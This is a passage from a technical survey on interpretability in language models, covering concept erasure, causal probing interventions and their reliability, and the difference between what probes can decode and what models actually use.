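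Removing random directions is a weak control, however. A few dozen random directions in a 768-dimensional space account for little of the variation between vectors, while the directions that separate parts of speech probably account for a lot. A stricter control would remove random directions that account for as much total variance as the part-of-speech directions.

Kumar and colleagues' objection about correlated features still applies to least-squares erasure. If profession predicts gender, the average vectors for the two genders also differ in what they encode about profession, so making the averages equal has to change that information too. No method can remove all linear information about one property and leave a correlated property untouched.

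The method also leaves non-linear traces. In the earlier example where a label applies when exactly one of two numbers is positive, both classes have the average $(0, 0)$, so the method changes nothing and the next layer can still compute the label easily. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each group of examples with the same task label, because an attribute erased over the whole dataset can remain readable within the groups. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can hide a property from every non-linear reader without also destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data was generated.

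### Parts of speech in LLaMA and Pythia

A later layer may rebuild what an experimenter removes from an earlier one, so Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of seven language models with 160 million to 30 billion parameters. They worked upwards, fitting each layer's erasure on vectors computed with the erasures below it already applied. The table gives each model's error in predicting text, in bits per byte (lower is better). The last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

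| Model | Unchanged | Random erasure | Parts of speech erased | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues see strong evidence here that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, but its size doesn't measure how much parts of speech matter. After the erasure, the two largest Pythia models predict worse than a predictor that ignores context. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use how common each token is, so the erasure must have broken something else as well, perhaps by giving the layers inputs unlike any they met in training. A cruder erasure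 method raised the error further in all seven models, to 3.24 bits in LLaMA 7B, and would have made parts of speech look even more important.

### Measuring whether an intervention did what it should

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) reply to Kumar and colleagues that critics had tested only linear removal and had asked whether a model could be retrained to use a property, rather than whether an existing model already uses it. The first objection is fair, and Canby and colleagues followed it up by comparing removal with interventions that change a property's value. The second doesn't fit Kumar and colleagues well, because they kept the task classifier frozen in their main experiments.

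They judge an intervention with validation probes, which they train on separate data. Completeness $C$ measures how close the validation probe's probabilities for the target property come to the intended ones. If an edit should turn a singular subject into a plural one and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. After a removal, the probe should give every value the same probability. Selectivity $S$ measures how little the probabilities for other properties change. (It has nothing to do with the selectivity of control tasks.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

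$$R = \frac{2\,C\,S}{C + S}$$

With completeness $C = 0.9$ and selectivity $S = 0.6$, reliability is 0.72. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but near-zero completeness, so its reliability is also near zero.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods of editing BERT's representations, using sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"). No method was reliable in every layer. Removing a property was far less reliable than changing its value, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb. Non-linear edits worked better in early and middle layers, and linear ones in later layers. A linear edit in a middle layer may therefore show no effect where a non-linear edit would.

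The advantage of changing a value over removing it makes sense, because a vector edited from singular to plural resembles others that the model has processed, while a vector with no grammatical number may not. But the probes used to validate an edit can miss the same information as the probe that guided it. Even a reliable edit does not guarantee a consistent effect on the model's behaviour. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that Tucker and colleagues found in 2021 that edits guided by syntactic probes could change a model's behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

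*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, again on agreement and on other grammatical contrasts. By default it intervenes in the final layer. Because little computation remains after that layer, the intervention can show that the grammatical number encoded in the final vector affects the choice of verb, but not how earlier layers computed it.

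### Readable directions that do little in current models

Several studies from 2026 followed a successful probe with an intervention and found little or no effect. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used small multilayer probes to predict which animal a model would name in its next sentence. The probes did fairly well on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with F1 scores near 0.6. The researchers then replaced the features the probes had found with those from another prompt, but every model they tried switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases. The models may not use these features to choose the animal, or the edit may have missed part of what they use. A failed intervention does not show which explanation is right unless the same kind of edit has worked on a property the model is known to use.

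*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) comes closer to separating what a probe can read from what the model uses. It breaks down a true-or-false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into the features of a sparse autoencoder and ranks them twice, by how closely they align with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer depends on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Switching off the features that mattered only to the probe did change the probe's reading. Researchers who rank neurons by their weights in a probe, as Dalvi and colleagues did, may therefore be ranking them by their importance to the probe rather than to the model.

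### What decodability without use is good for

Some questions are about the representation and not about the model's behaviour, and for these a probe without an intervention is the right tool. Privacy is one. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe on the speech model wav2vec2-base identified speakers with 94.5% balanced accuracy. Anyone who obtains the vectors can train such a probe, so the risk is the same whether or not the model itself makes any use of the speaker's identity. (The probe for speech sounds reached 70.3%, which does not mean that the speaker matters more to the model than the sounds do.)

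Ravichander and colleagues point out that someone reusing a model's vectors in another system can use a probe to find out what the vectors contain, however the information got there.

A probe can also recover the correct answer when the model outputs a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on the final layer, using only trials in which the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In the hardest setting it described, the probe found the correct answer in 73.9% of those trials, 37 times the rate of guessing. The information had not been lost, so an engineer would look for the fault in how the model retrieves it.

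Probes take less work to run than interventions, so a researcher can use them to decide where to try intervening, but the kind of probe matters. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes on the full vector were essentially perfect in two multimodal models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. In Chameleon-7B they were perfect at every layer, so they could not show where to intervene. At the layers of interest, probes restricted to a single dimension were 100% accurate in Chameleon-7B, where an intervention along one dimension worked, but only 73% accurate in BAGEL, where neither this nor an intervention along several dimensions had the intended selective effect.
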